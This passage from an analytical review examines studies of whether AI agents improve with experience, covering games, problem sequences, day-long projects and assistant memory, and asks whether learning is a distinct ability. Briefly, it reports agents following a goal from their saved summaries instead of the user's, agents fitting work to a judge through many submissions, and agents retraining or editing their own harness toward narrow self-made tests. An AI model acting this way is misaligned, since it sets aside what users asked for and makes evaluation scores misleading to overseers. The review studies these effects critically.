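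The median player improved on these measures within the first ten games. Eight other measures track skills specific to each game by comparing the first three games with the last three.

| Game | Measure | Players who improved |
|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row | Agreement with the solver | 12 of 12 |
| Four in a Row | Early control of the centre | 12 of 12 |
| Four in a Row | Choices in critical positions | 11 of 12 |
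| Six-by-six Othello | Choices in critical positions | 10 of 11 |
| Six-by-six Othello | Keeping more available moves than the opponent | 7 of 11 |
| CircleCat | Lengthening the cat's escape path | 9 of 9 |
| CircleCat | Reducing the exits within its reach | 9 of 9 |
| CircleCat | Shrinking the area within its reach | 8 of 9 |

If scores changed only by chance, about half the players would improve on each measure. All 12 would improve only once in 4,096 times, whereas seven or more out of 11 would improve about 27 per cent of the time. Most of these results are therefore strong evidence that people changed how they played. However, the eight measures are not independent, and the main results omit others that were tried.

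Win rates would have shown almost none of this. Between the first ten and last ten games, the median player's win rate rose from 0 to 10 per cent in Four in a Row but stayed at 0 per cent in Othello and at 20 per cent in CircleCat. For someone who played only 11 games, nine count in both periods, so the two win rates can differ only slightly.

The agents used four methods of learning from experience: CEL, EvoTest, EvolveR and ReasoningBank. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* doesn't name the language model the agents ran on, so a stronger model might have done better. It finds that agents sometimes made better decisions for a while and then relapsed, and concludes that their gains are noisier and less durable than people's.

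The comparison makes people look steadier than it should. The human curve is a median over 9 to 12 players, while each agent curve appears to follow a single series of games, which fluctuates more. The agents also had more games in which to lose any gains. They played 128 episodes according to the main text, or 75 according to the appendix, whereas people averaged about 22 games. Nobody knows whether the human improvements would have lasted for 75. However, the longer series strengthens the finding that the agents did not improve stably, because they had at least three times as much practice.

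Some of the agents' failures had little to do with memory. In its fiftieth game of Four in a Row, CEL misjudged the board, chose a move that it believed would complete a vertical line, and went on to lose. An agent that can't work out the result of its own move will struggle to apply any lesson. A loss in CircleCat is closer to a failure of learning. CEL's notes already advised closing gaps shared by several escape routes, but CEL reacted too late and the cat escaped. CEL then lengthened its notes by about a tenth, and in the next game the cat escaped through the same cell.

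### The best of up to thirty students

Li and colleagues had 21 to 30 college students play each of the twenty games in Learn2Play Bench using the same interface as the agents. The students could not use AI tools or code. They were paid for taking part, with bonuses for the highest scores.

| Player | Peak | Mean | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human record in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 | +7.33 |
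| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 | +6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | +5.22 |
| Top three human records in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | +18.9 | +5.54 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 | +6.30 |
| Opus 5 without memory | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 | −1.08 |
| Average of all students | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 | +2.72 |

The human record of 84.3 is the highest peak in the study, but it combines the scores of different students. For each game, Li and colleagues chose the student with the highest peak, so the figure may include up to twenty people. Even if 25 students were equally skilled, the luckiest would on average score about two standard deviations above the rest. The agents' figures, by contrast, average three trials without this selection.

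Selecting the agents' results in the same way removes the human lead. The highest of three numbers exceeds their average by at least the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{3}$. Applied to the published spread of Claude Code's results in only twelve of the games, this bound implies that its best trial in each game would give an overall peak of at least 84.5. In those twelve games, the best human record beats the best agent configuration in three, ties with it in four and loses to it in five.

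Some human peaks also don't reflect learning across episodes. In PrimordialSoup, a game about combining chemicals, and in Haunted Inn, the selected students reached 100 in their first episode. When several students had the same peak, Li and colleagues preferred those who reached it earliest, which favours people with little left to gain. The human gain of +21.6 may therefore understate how much the fastest learners improved. The human slope is the steepest in the table, but selection may also have made it steeper. In at least four games, the chosen student peaked in the fifth and last episode, which carries the most weight in a slope.

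Ten of the eleven backbones in OpenCode gained more than the average student's +10.4, and even agents without memory peaked above the average student's 43.6. Students probably did learn, since their average gain was clearly positive, but there is no equivalent of the no-memory control for people. The scores also don't measure how hard each student tried. In Model Auditor, where the player has to predict a machine's outputs, one of the two top students made 40, 17, 17, 1 and 0 test inputs over five episodes. The student may have lost interest or become confident too soon.

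### Variety and repetition

Li and colleagues suggest that top players reach higher peaks because they try more varied strategies. Their evidence comes from the ten games that repeat the same instance. They compare the sequences of actions in consecutive episodes using

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{2M}{|a|+|b|},$$

where $M$ is the total length of the matching blocks and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the sequences. The average was 0.54 over 150 pairs of episodes from the top three students in each game, and 0.66 over 918 pairs from agents.

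Those agents all used Opus 5 with one of six memory set-ups, including the no-memory control. None used OpenCode or Claude Code, where Opus 5 learned best. An agent without memory can repeat itself simply because it reasons the same way each time, not because it has decided to stick with a successful plan. In Grapevine, a game about spreading a rumour through a network, Opus 5 without memory got the same score in all fifteen episodes. Greater variety also isn't always better, since a player who has found an excellent plan has good reason to repeat it.

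Li and colleagues also looked at the episode that followed a fall in score. The students set a new personal best in 13 of 39 cases (33 per cent), and the agents did so in 52 of 238 (22 per cent). A difference of this size could easily be luck. The comparison is also biased towards the students, because Li and colleagues selected them for their high peaks, and a series with a high peak is more likely to contain a late personal best.

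### Which human advantages hold up

People and agents learn under different conditions even when they play the same number of games. People bring habits from other games, such as looking for keys to locked doors, and someone with no recent experience of Four in a Row may have played it for years as a child. Agents have knowledge from their training text. Newly invented rules reduce both advantages, but not necessarily by the same amount. An agent can also reread an exact record of earlier episodes if its harness keeps one, and some harnesses let it write programs. In Model Auditor, Opus 5 used a program to find the hidden rule and check that no other solution fitted, but the students weren't allowed to use one.

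Only a few selected students reached higher peaks than the agents, and their advantage disappears when the agents' best trials are selected too. There is better evidence that the top students played in more varied ways, at least compared with these six set-ups. It is still unknown whether this variety caused their high scores. Li and colleagues could test this by asking agents to vary their plans and checking whether the agents' peaks rise.

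People plausibly improve faster than agents in Twenty Questions and the three board games, but not in general. The 2024 models in the Twenty Questions study are too old to represent current agents, and in Learn2Play Bench most of the 2026 models gained more than the average student. The strongest evidence that people improve faster comes from the board games, where nearly all of them made better decisions after a dozen or two attempts, while the agents had not improved reliably after 75. Running those games with a named 2026 model in a harness such as Claude Code would show whether people still improve faster.

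## Learning measured on problem sequences and long working tasks

In a game, an agent faces similar situations many times and gets a score for each attempt. Other kinds of work are less repetitive, and their feedback is often harder to interpret. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure improvement on written problems, day-long projects and personal assistant tasks.

### Seven related problems in a row

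*EvaLearn* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) arranges 648 new problems into 182 sequences of seven. Each sequence contains one type of task: summarising, classifying, extracting information, logic, mathematics, or sequential reasoning, such as following directions through a maze. Logic accounts for 102 of the sequences. The order within each sequence is random, so later problems aren't deliberately made harder.

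The language model solves the problems in order, without tools. In the main condition, its prompt contains the earlier problems in the sequence, its own answers and a judge's feedback on them. The judge, GPT-4o, follows a rubric that a person wrote for each problem. Human checkers found its grading over 95 per cent accurate. However, rubrics often contain the correct answer and list what a response must mention, so a model may learn from the feedback how to satisfy the rubrics as well as how to solve the problems.

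Dou and colleagues use five measures:

- the share of all problems that the model solves
- the slope of its accuracy from the first position in the sequence to the seventh
- the average position of its first correct answer
- the average length of its longest run of correct answers
- its accuracy after leaving out the first few problems

Only the slope is a learning score. The others also reward a model that was good from the start. For example, if a model solves every problem with probability $p$ and never learns, its first correct answer comes on average at position

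$$\frac{1-(1-p)^8}{p},$$

where a sequence with no correct answer counts as position 8. With o3-mini's accuracy on each type of task, this gives between 1.50 and 1.58, depending on how the average weights the types. The published figure for o3-mini is 1.57, so this measure gives no sign of learning beyond what its accuracy already shows.

The researchers tested nine models, most of them from late 2024 or early 2025. They compared feedback with three other conditions: solving each problem alone, seeing three fixed examples of the same type of task, and seeing the earlier problems in the sequence with correct answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

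| Model | Alone | Three fixed examples | Earlier problems with correct answers | Own attempts with feedback | Feedback minus alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 64.8 | +10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.4 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 35.6 | +7.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 31.2 | 30.6 | 35.2 | 37.4 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.8 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 25.5 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 32.7 | +0.1 |
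| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 31.3 | 25.7 | 29.0 | 31.2 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.5 | 40.0 | 36.4 | 41.5 | −2.0 |
| Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | 57.1 | 51.4 | 54.3 | 51.6 | −5.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7 | 41.9 | 48.2 | 46.4 | −9.3 |

With feedback, three models did clearly better and two did clearly worse. The scores of the other four changed by two points or less, two up and two down, which chance could explain.

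The fixed examples raised o3-mini's score by 5.7 points, more than half of what it gained with feedback, so much of its improvement may come from seeing any solved problems of the same type. DeepSeek-R1 lost 13.8 points with the fixed examples, more than it lost with feedback, so bad lessons from its own attempts can't be the only cause of its decline. It seems to do worse whenever the prompt contains other problems.

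Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are better evidence of learning within a sequence. Its accuracy rose by 2.08 percentage points per problem, about three times the standard error. A line with that slope, drawn through its average accuracy, starts at 29.4 per cent and ends at 41.8 per cent. The starting value is close to the 28.4 per cent it scored when it solved the problems separately. The slopes for single types of task are much less certain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking's slope of 1.89 on sequential reasoning has a standard error of about 2.3 and comes from 17 sequences, though Dou and colleagues describe it as meaningful.

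They also present DeepSeek-R1's answer to a sliding puzzle as a case of genuine learning from experience. The model struggled, recalled that the solution to an earlier puzzle began with several upward moves, and gave a similar list of moves. But the third move would take the empty space off the top of the board, and the final arrangement the model describes isn't the target, so this is a better example of earlier experience doing harm.

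Dou and colleagues conclude that models with greater static ability (accuracy on problems solved alone) have no clear advantage in learning. Across the nine models, the correlation between static ability and the gain from feedback is −0.40, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.84 to 0.36, so the data fit anything from a strong negative relation to a moderate positive one. Their claim that models trained to reason at length learn better has less support. Of the four such models, two improved with feedback and two got worse, and their average gain was smaller than that of the other five.

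### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) gives an agent one large task and at least 12 hours to work on it. Of its 134 tasks, 39 are in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in optimisation, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, and 13 in formal mathematics; the other 8 are games. The agent can run its own tests at any time. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which checks it against hidden cases or private criteria and returns a score or comments. The harness also scores the work at regular intervals but does not show the agent these scores.

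Five models ran each task three times. Opus 4.8, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked in Claude Code, and the two GPT models in Codex. The table gives the average score out of 100.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours | Gain from 2 to 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 | +12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 | +11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 | +9.6 |
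| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 | +11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 | +7.7 |

These are best-so-far scores, so they can't fall. If an agent ruins a good program in its ninth hour, its curve stays at the earlier level.

Averaged over all the tasks, the curves follow what ByteDance Seed calls a log-sigmoid law:

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\mathrm{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the time when the agent reaches half of it, and $\beta$ is the steepness of the rise. For Opus 4.8, a ceiling of 54.75, a midpoint of 48 minutes and a $\beta$ of 1 give a curve within 0.3 points of the published scores at 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 hours. The same form fits runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks. The curves for single tasks look quite different, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

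ByteDance Seed explains the law by treating a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes its neighbours easier to reach. If $x$ is the share already achieved, the rate of progress is proportional to $x(1-x)$. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. When time is measured on a logarithmic scale, this gives the formula above.

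The same curve can arise without any learning. Suppose each point on the benchmark falls to a lucky attempt at a constant rate $\lambda$, and the rates vary between points according to an exponential distribution with mean $m$. The expected share achieved by time $t$ is then

$$1-\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda t}\right]=\frac{mt}{1+mt}=\frac{1}{1+(1/m)/t},$$

which is the log-sigmoid with $\beta=1$ and a midpoint of $1/m$. A close fit therefore doesn't show that the agents learned. Three other S-shaped curves also fit nearly as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points against 0.39 for the log-sigmoid.

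A separate experiment tested directly for luck. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 either worked for 12 hours without a break or made six fresh two-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. The total time was matched, like the budget in SAGE. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best fresh attempt scored 36.1. Under the lucky-attempt model, the two conditions would have scored the same, because starting again would be no disadvantage.

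The difference of 6.9 points still reflects both learning and progress on an unfinished program. An agent that starts again loses its half-written program as well as its notes and the feedback it received. Some of these tasks need thousands of lines of code, which may take longer than two hours to write even if the agent has nothing left to learn. To measure how much the program and the notes each contribute, one fresh agent could continue from the saved program without the notes, and another could start a new program with the notes.

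Opus 4.8 also did better on 42 tasks with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, but the advantage fell from 5.8 points after two hours to 4.4 after twelve. If the larger window helped mainly by preserving experience for the model to learn from, the advantage should have grown as experience accumulated.

The logs contain clearer signs that agents use feedback. In one task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reconstruct the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. It made 224 submissions, but only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. After several general repairs failed, the scores for the separate parts showed that the part on the source's motion was the weakest. The agent concentrated on that part and raised the part's score from 64.2 to 89.0 in 17 submissions, which added about 7 points to the total. But the same judge supplied both the feedback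 and the final score, and with so many submissions an agent can fit its work to one particular test.

ByteDance Seed also claims that learning speed doubles about every three months. It measures learning speed as the points a model gains in two hours on 18 tasks where different models' first attempts score about the same, averaging 7 or so out of 100. This gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Choosing tasks with similar starting scores removes an obvious advantage for stronger models. But scores this low can't show much difference in what the models already know, and a better programmer will get more done in two hours even if it learns nothing from the feedback. The trend is good evidence that models are progressing faster on these tasks, but weaker evidence that they are learning faster.

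### The same tasks with and without saved experience

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether information saved from one session helps a personal assistant in another, using 26 series of tasks with 204 episodes in all. The harness clears the conversation after each episode, so only saved files, memories and skills carry over. Each test episode runs once with access to this material and once without it, using the same prompt, tools, grader and random seed. The difference between the two scores is the gain from experience.

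The tasks cover four abilities. Memory tasks require the agent to recall a fact or preference from an earlier session. Procedural tasks require it to reuse a technical routine it has already worked through. In information-gathering tasks, the experimenters put the answer into storage beforehand and test whether the agent looks for it. In update tasks, the agent must follow a later instruction that replaces an earlier one.

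| Model | Score without experience | Score with experience | Gain | Memory | Procedures | Information gathering | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.75 | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.19 | +0.07 | +0.34 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.71 | +0.20 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +0.11 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | +0.20 | +0.32 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.67 | +0.19 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.28 |
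| Kimi K2.6 | 0.57 | 0.73 | +0.17 | +0.33 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.17 | +0.33 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.18 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.53 | 0.66 | +0.13 | +0.26 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.12 |

All seven models improved in the Hermes harness, and each gained more in memory and updates than in procedures and information gathering. The models started at similar levels, so differences in starting score explain little of this. The results are averages of three runs, and MiniMax-M2.7's gain had a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs. If the other models vary as much, GPT-5.4's lead over MiniMax-M2.7 is probably real, but the order of the models with gains between +0.17 and +0.20 means little.

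The large gains from memory also follow partly from how the tasks are designed. A user's preference is often impossible to guess, so an agent without saved experience can't do well. The agent also doesn't have to discover the preference, because an earlier episode contains it. These tasks measure whether an agent keeps and applies information, which is only part of learning.

With MiniMax-M2.7 as the backbone throughout, two other existing harnesses gained 0.13 and 0.12, while a third, Agent-Zero, lost 0.08. Saved experience lowered Agent-Zero's memory score by 0.27. Xue and colleagues also score whether the logs contain the expected steps, such as saving a fact and later reading it. Hermes and another harness, nanobot, both gained 0.13, but Hermes scored 0.64 on this measure and nanobot 0.57. The researchers acknowledge that following the expected steps doesn't prove those steps caused the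 gain. They suggest deleting or corrupting a saved item to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

A harness designer who looks only at the gain can choose a worse assistant. One change meant to improve Hermes made the agent consult its memory before it answered any question that depended on the past. This raised the gain from 0.13 to 0.17, the highest of any version, but lowered the score with experience from 0.66 to 0.55. The gain grew because the score without experience fell further, from 0.53 to 0.38.

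### When saved experience does harm

On the update tasks, Hermes often recorded a correction during the session in which the user gave it, but in the next session it read an older file and repeated the outdated answer. Hermes+, a version with five changes, replaces old values with new ones at the end of each episode. With MiniMax-M2.7, its average gain on updates was 0.24, twice that of Hermes, but the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.01 to 0.09. Its overall score with experience was still 0.66.

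True information can also do harm if it is too general. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) examines web-browsing tasks in which an agent succeeded without its summaries of past experience and failed with them. Some agents, especially those with smaller models, pursued a goal that the summary suggested instead of the user's. Others assumed that a page still had the layout they remembered, or stopped early because the summary implied that a certain item must exist. These cases show how summaries can mislead an agent, but not how often they do, because some tasks will go from success to failure by chance and the selection leaves out tasks where the summary helped.

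Agents face a harder problem when they must also decide what to learn. *Aspire* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent only a broad goal, comparable to becoming a better physicist. The agent chooses its own training data and tests, and may change either the model's weights or the harness. Experts wrote 520 test items for six such goals, and the agent never sees the items.

Agents could carry out the training and edit the harness, but improvements from changed weights were rare and unstable. The best agent-produced harness scored below Qwen-Agent, a harness built by people. Agents often trained on unsuitable data and relied on overly narrow tests, so gains on their own tests didn't carry over to the hidden ones. Further searching and training sometimes erased earlier improvements, and an agent can't go back to its best version if its own tests don't show which version that was.

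*RSI-Env* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. With an open-ended goal and no benchmark feedback, an agent changed its harness and raised its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 65.2 to 73.2 per cent. Its score on AIME 2026 rose from 53.3 to 56.7 per cent, which is one more problem out of 30, but its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 82.0 to 77.2 per cent. When the goal was to improve knowledge, SimpleQA rose to 88.0 per cent, but GPQA Diamond fell to 53.0. That is about 24 fewer correct answers out of 198, compared with 16 more with the open-ended goal. Testing the agent on only one of these benchmarks would have missed the trade-off.

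### Comparison with the findings from games

Experience helps most, in games and elsewhere, when it supplies specific information that is still true at the next attempt. The assistants in *PAST-Bench* gained most from facts and corrections, and Opus 5 did well in SynergyCorp once it knew what the objects on the desks meant. Skill is harder to carry over. The assistants gained less from procedures, and in Haunted Inn knowing all the taboos did not bring the highest score.

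The harm also resembles what happened in GemForge. DeepSeek-R1 forced one puzzle's solution pattern onto another, much as Opus 5 drew too broad a rule from one failed fusion. Outdated information is a larger danger for assistants because users change their minds and websites change their layout, while most of the games keep the same rules throughout a series. The closest parallel among the games is the version of LastStand in which groups of tiles fall together.

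Other differences come from how scores are recorded. The curves in *EdgeBench* rise steadily partly because they show the best score so far, while many of the game studies record each new result. A best-so-far curve would not have shown Doubao's fall to zero on CATArena's programming problems or the late losses of both Claude models in LastStand. Best-so-far scores suit a project where the agent can save its best program and submit it, but they are a poor guide to an assistant that will keep changing after the test.

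The slowdown is less likely to come from how improvement is measured, because it appears under both kinds of measure. On *EdgeBench*, Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours but 0.4 between the tenth and twelfth. Gains also faded in CATArena's longer Gomoku series, where scores could fall.

The source of the feedback matters too. Games and the judge in *EdgeBench* return scores that the agent can usually trust, but in *Aspire* the agent has to build its own test before it can tell whether it has improved. *S³Gym* found hardly any relation between judging moves well and learning, but its agents could also see how each move changed the board. An agent that trains itself towards a vague goal has no such record to help it correct a bad test.

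## Whether learning can be separated from task success

Two models that perform equally well without experience can make very different use of it, and a test without feedback would miss this difference. In *EvaLearn*, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved almost the same share of the problems without feedback, but feedback on earlier problems lowered DeepSeek-R1's score and raised o3-mini's.

Cases like this are the best argument for treating learning as a separate ability. Fu and colleagues take that position, but they state it much more strongly in some places than in others. Their abstract says that an agent's capacity to improve is "not strictly correlated" with its initial skill, which a single exception is enough to establish. Elsewhere they call the two independent and even orthogonal, which requires a correlation close to zero.

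A second view is that gains mostly follow general capability. To learn from a record, an agent has to read a long text, work out why an attempt failed, think of an alternative and plan around it. Models that are good at these things are good at most tasks, so stronger models should learn more from the same record. A learning score would then mostly measure general capability, which other tests can measure faster and at lower cost.

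The third view is that there is no single learning ability. In Poisoner, an agent learns to feed the king by eliminating tastes one by one. In CATArena it learns by repairing a program, and in *PAST-Bench* often by saving a user's preference in the right file. If an agent can be good at one of these and bad at the others, its "learning ability" is just an average of unrelated gains, and choosing different tasks would change how agents rank.

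### Starting scores and gains

Fu and colleagues report a "weak correlation" between starting score and slope across all their tasks, but give examples rather than coefficients. The correlations below, calculated from their published results, exclude SWE-Perf because its starting scores, all between 0.00 and 0.02, are rounded too coarsely.

| Task | Six minimal agents | 95 per cent interval | Five agents in the commercial tournament |
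|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | −0.55 | −0.94 to +0.48 | −0.59 |
| Texas Hold'em | +0.89 | +0.28 to +0.99 | −0.54 |
| Bridge | −0.15 | −0.86 to +0.75 | +0.16 |
| Chess | −0.48 | −0.93 to +0.55 | −0.19 |
| OIBench | −0.03 | −0.82 to +0.80 | −0.28 |

The data can't determine whether the minimal agents' correlations are weak. The correlations average about −0.07 across the four games, which fits the claim, but with six agents, each correlation's interval is so wide that it includes a strong relation in at least one direction.

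Single agents also have too much influence on the correlations. Claude 4 Sonnet had by far the best start and the steepest slope in Hold'em, and the Hold'em correlation drops from 0.89 to 0.43 without it. DeepSeek V3.1's chess programs never worked, and the chess correlation changes from −0.48 to +0.09 when that agent is removed.

Even a true correlation near zero would be hard to interpret. If stronger agents learn more, that raises the correlation, while ceilings and lucky starts lower it. These effects could cancel out, leaving a weak correlation between closely related quantities.

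Li and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Over all eleven backbones, the correlation between gain and peak score, again calculated from their table, is 0.89, although the backbone with the highest peak in OpenCode did not have the largest gain.

Part of this correlation is built in, because an agent that improves more reaches a higher peak. It is fairer to compare gain with the agent's starting level. Li and colleagues don't report that level, but if scores rise in a straight line, subtracting half the gain from the mean score gives the average of the opening episodes. Gain correlates with this estimated starting level at 0.79, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.94. GPT-5 Mini, which is last on both measures, accounts for some of the correlation, but it is still 0.70 without that model. Luck can't have produced the correlation, because a lucky opening raises the estimated starting level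 and lowers the gain.

This is much better evidence for the second view than anything CATArena offers for the first. Its one weakness is that the opening level covers the first two or three episodes of each game, and a fast learner will already have learned something by then. Someone who believes in a separate learning ability could therefore say that the opening level partly measures it.

The no-memory control avoids this problem for three backbones. Without memory, GPT-5 Mini averaged 30.5 and Kimi K3 averaged 31.9, a difference no larger than chance would produce. When the harness gave them the raw history of their earlier episodes, GPT-5 Mini's average rose by 6.8 points and Kimi K3's by 16.1. The gap between those two improvements is more than three times its standard error. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average without memory, 36.6, but its improvement of 11.6 points was between the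 other two.

So how well a model plays these games without experience is a poor guide to how much experience will help it. This doesn't show that learning is separate from general capability. The rules are hidden, so a model without memory has little to reason about, and a strong model may do hardly better than a weak one. Once there is a record to study, the stronger model can benefit from its better reasoning. GPT-5 Mini is a small model and makes poor use of the record, as the second view predicts.

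### Whether good learners stay good learners

If learning is a single ability, agents that learn well in one game should tend to learn well in others. A simple check is Kendall's W, which measures how closely several rankings of the same agents agree. It is 1 when the order is the same in every game, and it averages 1 divided by the number of games when the orders are random. None of the studies reports it, but it can be calculated from their tables.

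In CATArena's four games, the minimal agents' starting scores have a W of about 0.71, so agents that begin well in one game mostly begin well in the others. Their slopes have a W of 0.33, barely above the 0.25 that random rankings would give. Claude 4 Sonnet is the exception, with one of the three highest slopes in every game. An agent can also rank first without improving. In chess, DeepSeek did so because its score stayed at zero in all four rounds while every other agent's fell.

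The contrast is greater in Learn2Play Bench. Across sixteen of its games, rankings of the eleven backbones by peak score have a W of 0.45, while rankings by gain have a W of 0.07, close to the 0.06 that random rankings would average. Qwen 3.8 Max, which has the largest average gain, comes first in Lost and Found and tenth in Poisoner.

In *PAST-Bench*, the rankings of the seven models by gain on each of the four abilities agree only slightly more than expected by chance (Kendall's W is about 0.32, compared with 0.25 for chance). GPT-5.4 gained most in both memory and procedures, but GLM-5.1, which gained least in memory, gained most in information gathering and updates.

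These results favour the third view, although two other causes would also scramble the rankings. One is luck, since each gain in Learn2Play Bench comes from three trials of a single game. The other is that models with high early scores have little room to improve. In Dungeon, Opus 5 has the highest peak of the eleven, 98.8, but the smallest gain, 2.8, because it averaged 83.7 over all five episodes. In Plague, where the player must find the hidden carriers of a disease, Opus 5.5 scored 100 in the first episode of every trial, so it ranks tenth for gain. It may have worked out the rules during that episode, but a comparison between episodes can't detect learning within a single episode.

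Averaging over many games should reduce the effect of luck. Li and colleagues publish separate results for the ten fixed games and the ten reshuffled ones. The backbones' peaks correlate at 0.92 between the two sets, but their gains correlate at only 0.49. That 0.49 depends mostly on one game, RedEye, which counts three times in the average and in which GPT-6 Astra and both Opus models gained roughly 70 points or more. Without RedEye, the correlation falls to about 0.12.

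Backbones with higher overall peaks still show some tendency to gain more. Over the sixteen games, the six with the highest peaks have an average rank for gain of 5.4, where 1 is the largest gain, and the other five average 6.8. Random ranks would put both groups at 6. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce, but far too small to predict which backbone will learn most in a particular game. Grouping by peak also exaggerates the difference a little, because gains raise peaks.

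Psychologists have had the same argument about people. In *The Ability to Learn* (1946), Herbert Woodrow concluded that how much people improve with practice on one task is a poor predictor of how much they will improve on another. He denied that there was a general ability to learn, and that intelligence could be equated with it. But his evidence relies on gain scores, which are noisy and so correlate poorly even when the same ability produces them.

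Later work replaced simple gains with models that estimate starting level and growth together. *An Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) applied such a model to 1.3 million observations of students using online practice systems. The lower half of students started at about 55 per cent correct and the upper half at about 75 per cent, but students improved at nearly the same rate, about 2.5 percentage points with each chance to practise. If that holds for people generally, learning rate is separate from performance for an unexpected reason, which is that it varies little from person to person. However, such models also pull estimates towards the average, which can make learners look more alike than they are.

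Language model agents do seem to differ, since the backbones' average gains in OpenCode vary far more than their standard errors of about 2 points can explain. The students were all taking courses designed for people like them, while the eleven backbones differ in size, age and training.

### What a learning score measures

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is named for. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that AI researchers tend to report a score on a mathematics benchmark as if it were mathematical ability, without checking whether the test is valid in this sense. Contamination, wrong answer keys and chance can all make the score misrepresent the ability. Psychologists address this problem by modelling an unobserved ability that influences scores on several imperfect tests.

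When the method is applied to language models, Kearns finds that size predicts performance so strongly that the "ability" it extracts is often little more than a proxy for the number of parameters. A rival approach, based on the scaling laws that relate performance to size, ignores measurement error. The thesis combines the two approaches in a model where size influences a set of abilities, and those abilities produce the scores, with some error. Fitted to results from a public leaderboard, the combined model no longer contained the dominant factor that tracked size, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the scaling-law approach did.

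Agreement among several learning scores could mislead in the same way, because all of them might track model size. The companies behind most of the eleven backbones in Learn2Play Bench haven't published parameter counts, so nobody can fit this model to the backbones directly.

A cruder test doesn't need the sizes. A valid measure of learning should agree more closely with other measures of learning than with measures of something else. We can test this by comparing the two halves of Learn2Play Bench, which share no games or chance variation.

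| Comparison across the eleven backbones | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gain in fixed games with gain in reshuffled games | 0.49 |
| Gain in fixed games with opening level in reshuffled games | 0.76 |
| Gain in reshuffled games with opening level in fixed games | 0.82 |

Gain fails the test because a backbone's opening level in one set of games predicts its gain in the other set better than its gain in the first set does. This remains true when RedEye is excluded. The correlation between opening level and gain then drops from 0.76 to about 0.63, which is still far higher than the remaining correlation of 0.12 between the gains.

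The comparison favors opening levels because they are less noisy than gains, and noise weakens correlations. With only eleven backbones, the order of the three correlations could also change in another sample. Even so, the result casts doubt on reading these gains as a measure of learning alone.

### Dividing the credit between model and harness

A learning score belongs to a backbone and a harness together, so its validity also depends on which of them one wants to know about. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, separate the two for ordinary task success. Their method extends item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. The probability that model $m$ in harness $s$ solves task $j$ is

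$$P = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j),$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\theta_s$ is the harness's contribution, $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the task, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The method is useful for joining leaderboards. Two coding leaderboards rarely list the same agent, but they often share a model or a harness, and each shared part links the two scales. The method can also predict how an untested pairing of model and harness will perform, as long as each has been tested in other pairings. Ge and colleagues could check these predictions on only two of their four benchmarks, because the other two run every model in the same harness.

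Nothing in the equation changes with experience. One could add a term for it:

$$P_t = \sigma\left(\theta_m + \theta_s + (\lambda_m + \lambda_s)\,t - \beta_j\right).$$

Here $t$ is the number of earlier attempts, $\lambda_m$ is the model's learning rate and $\lambda_s$ is what the harness adds to it. A study that ran many models in many harnesses could estimate level and learning for each model and each harness.

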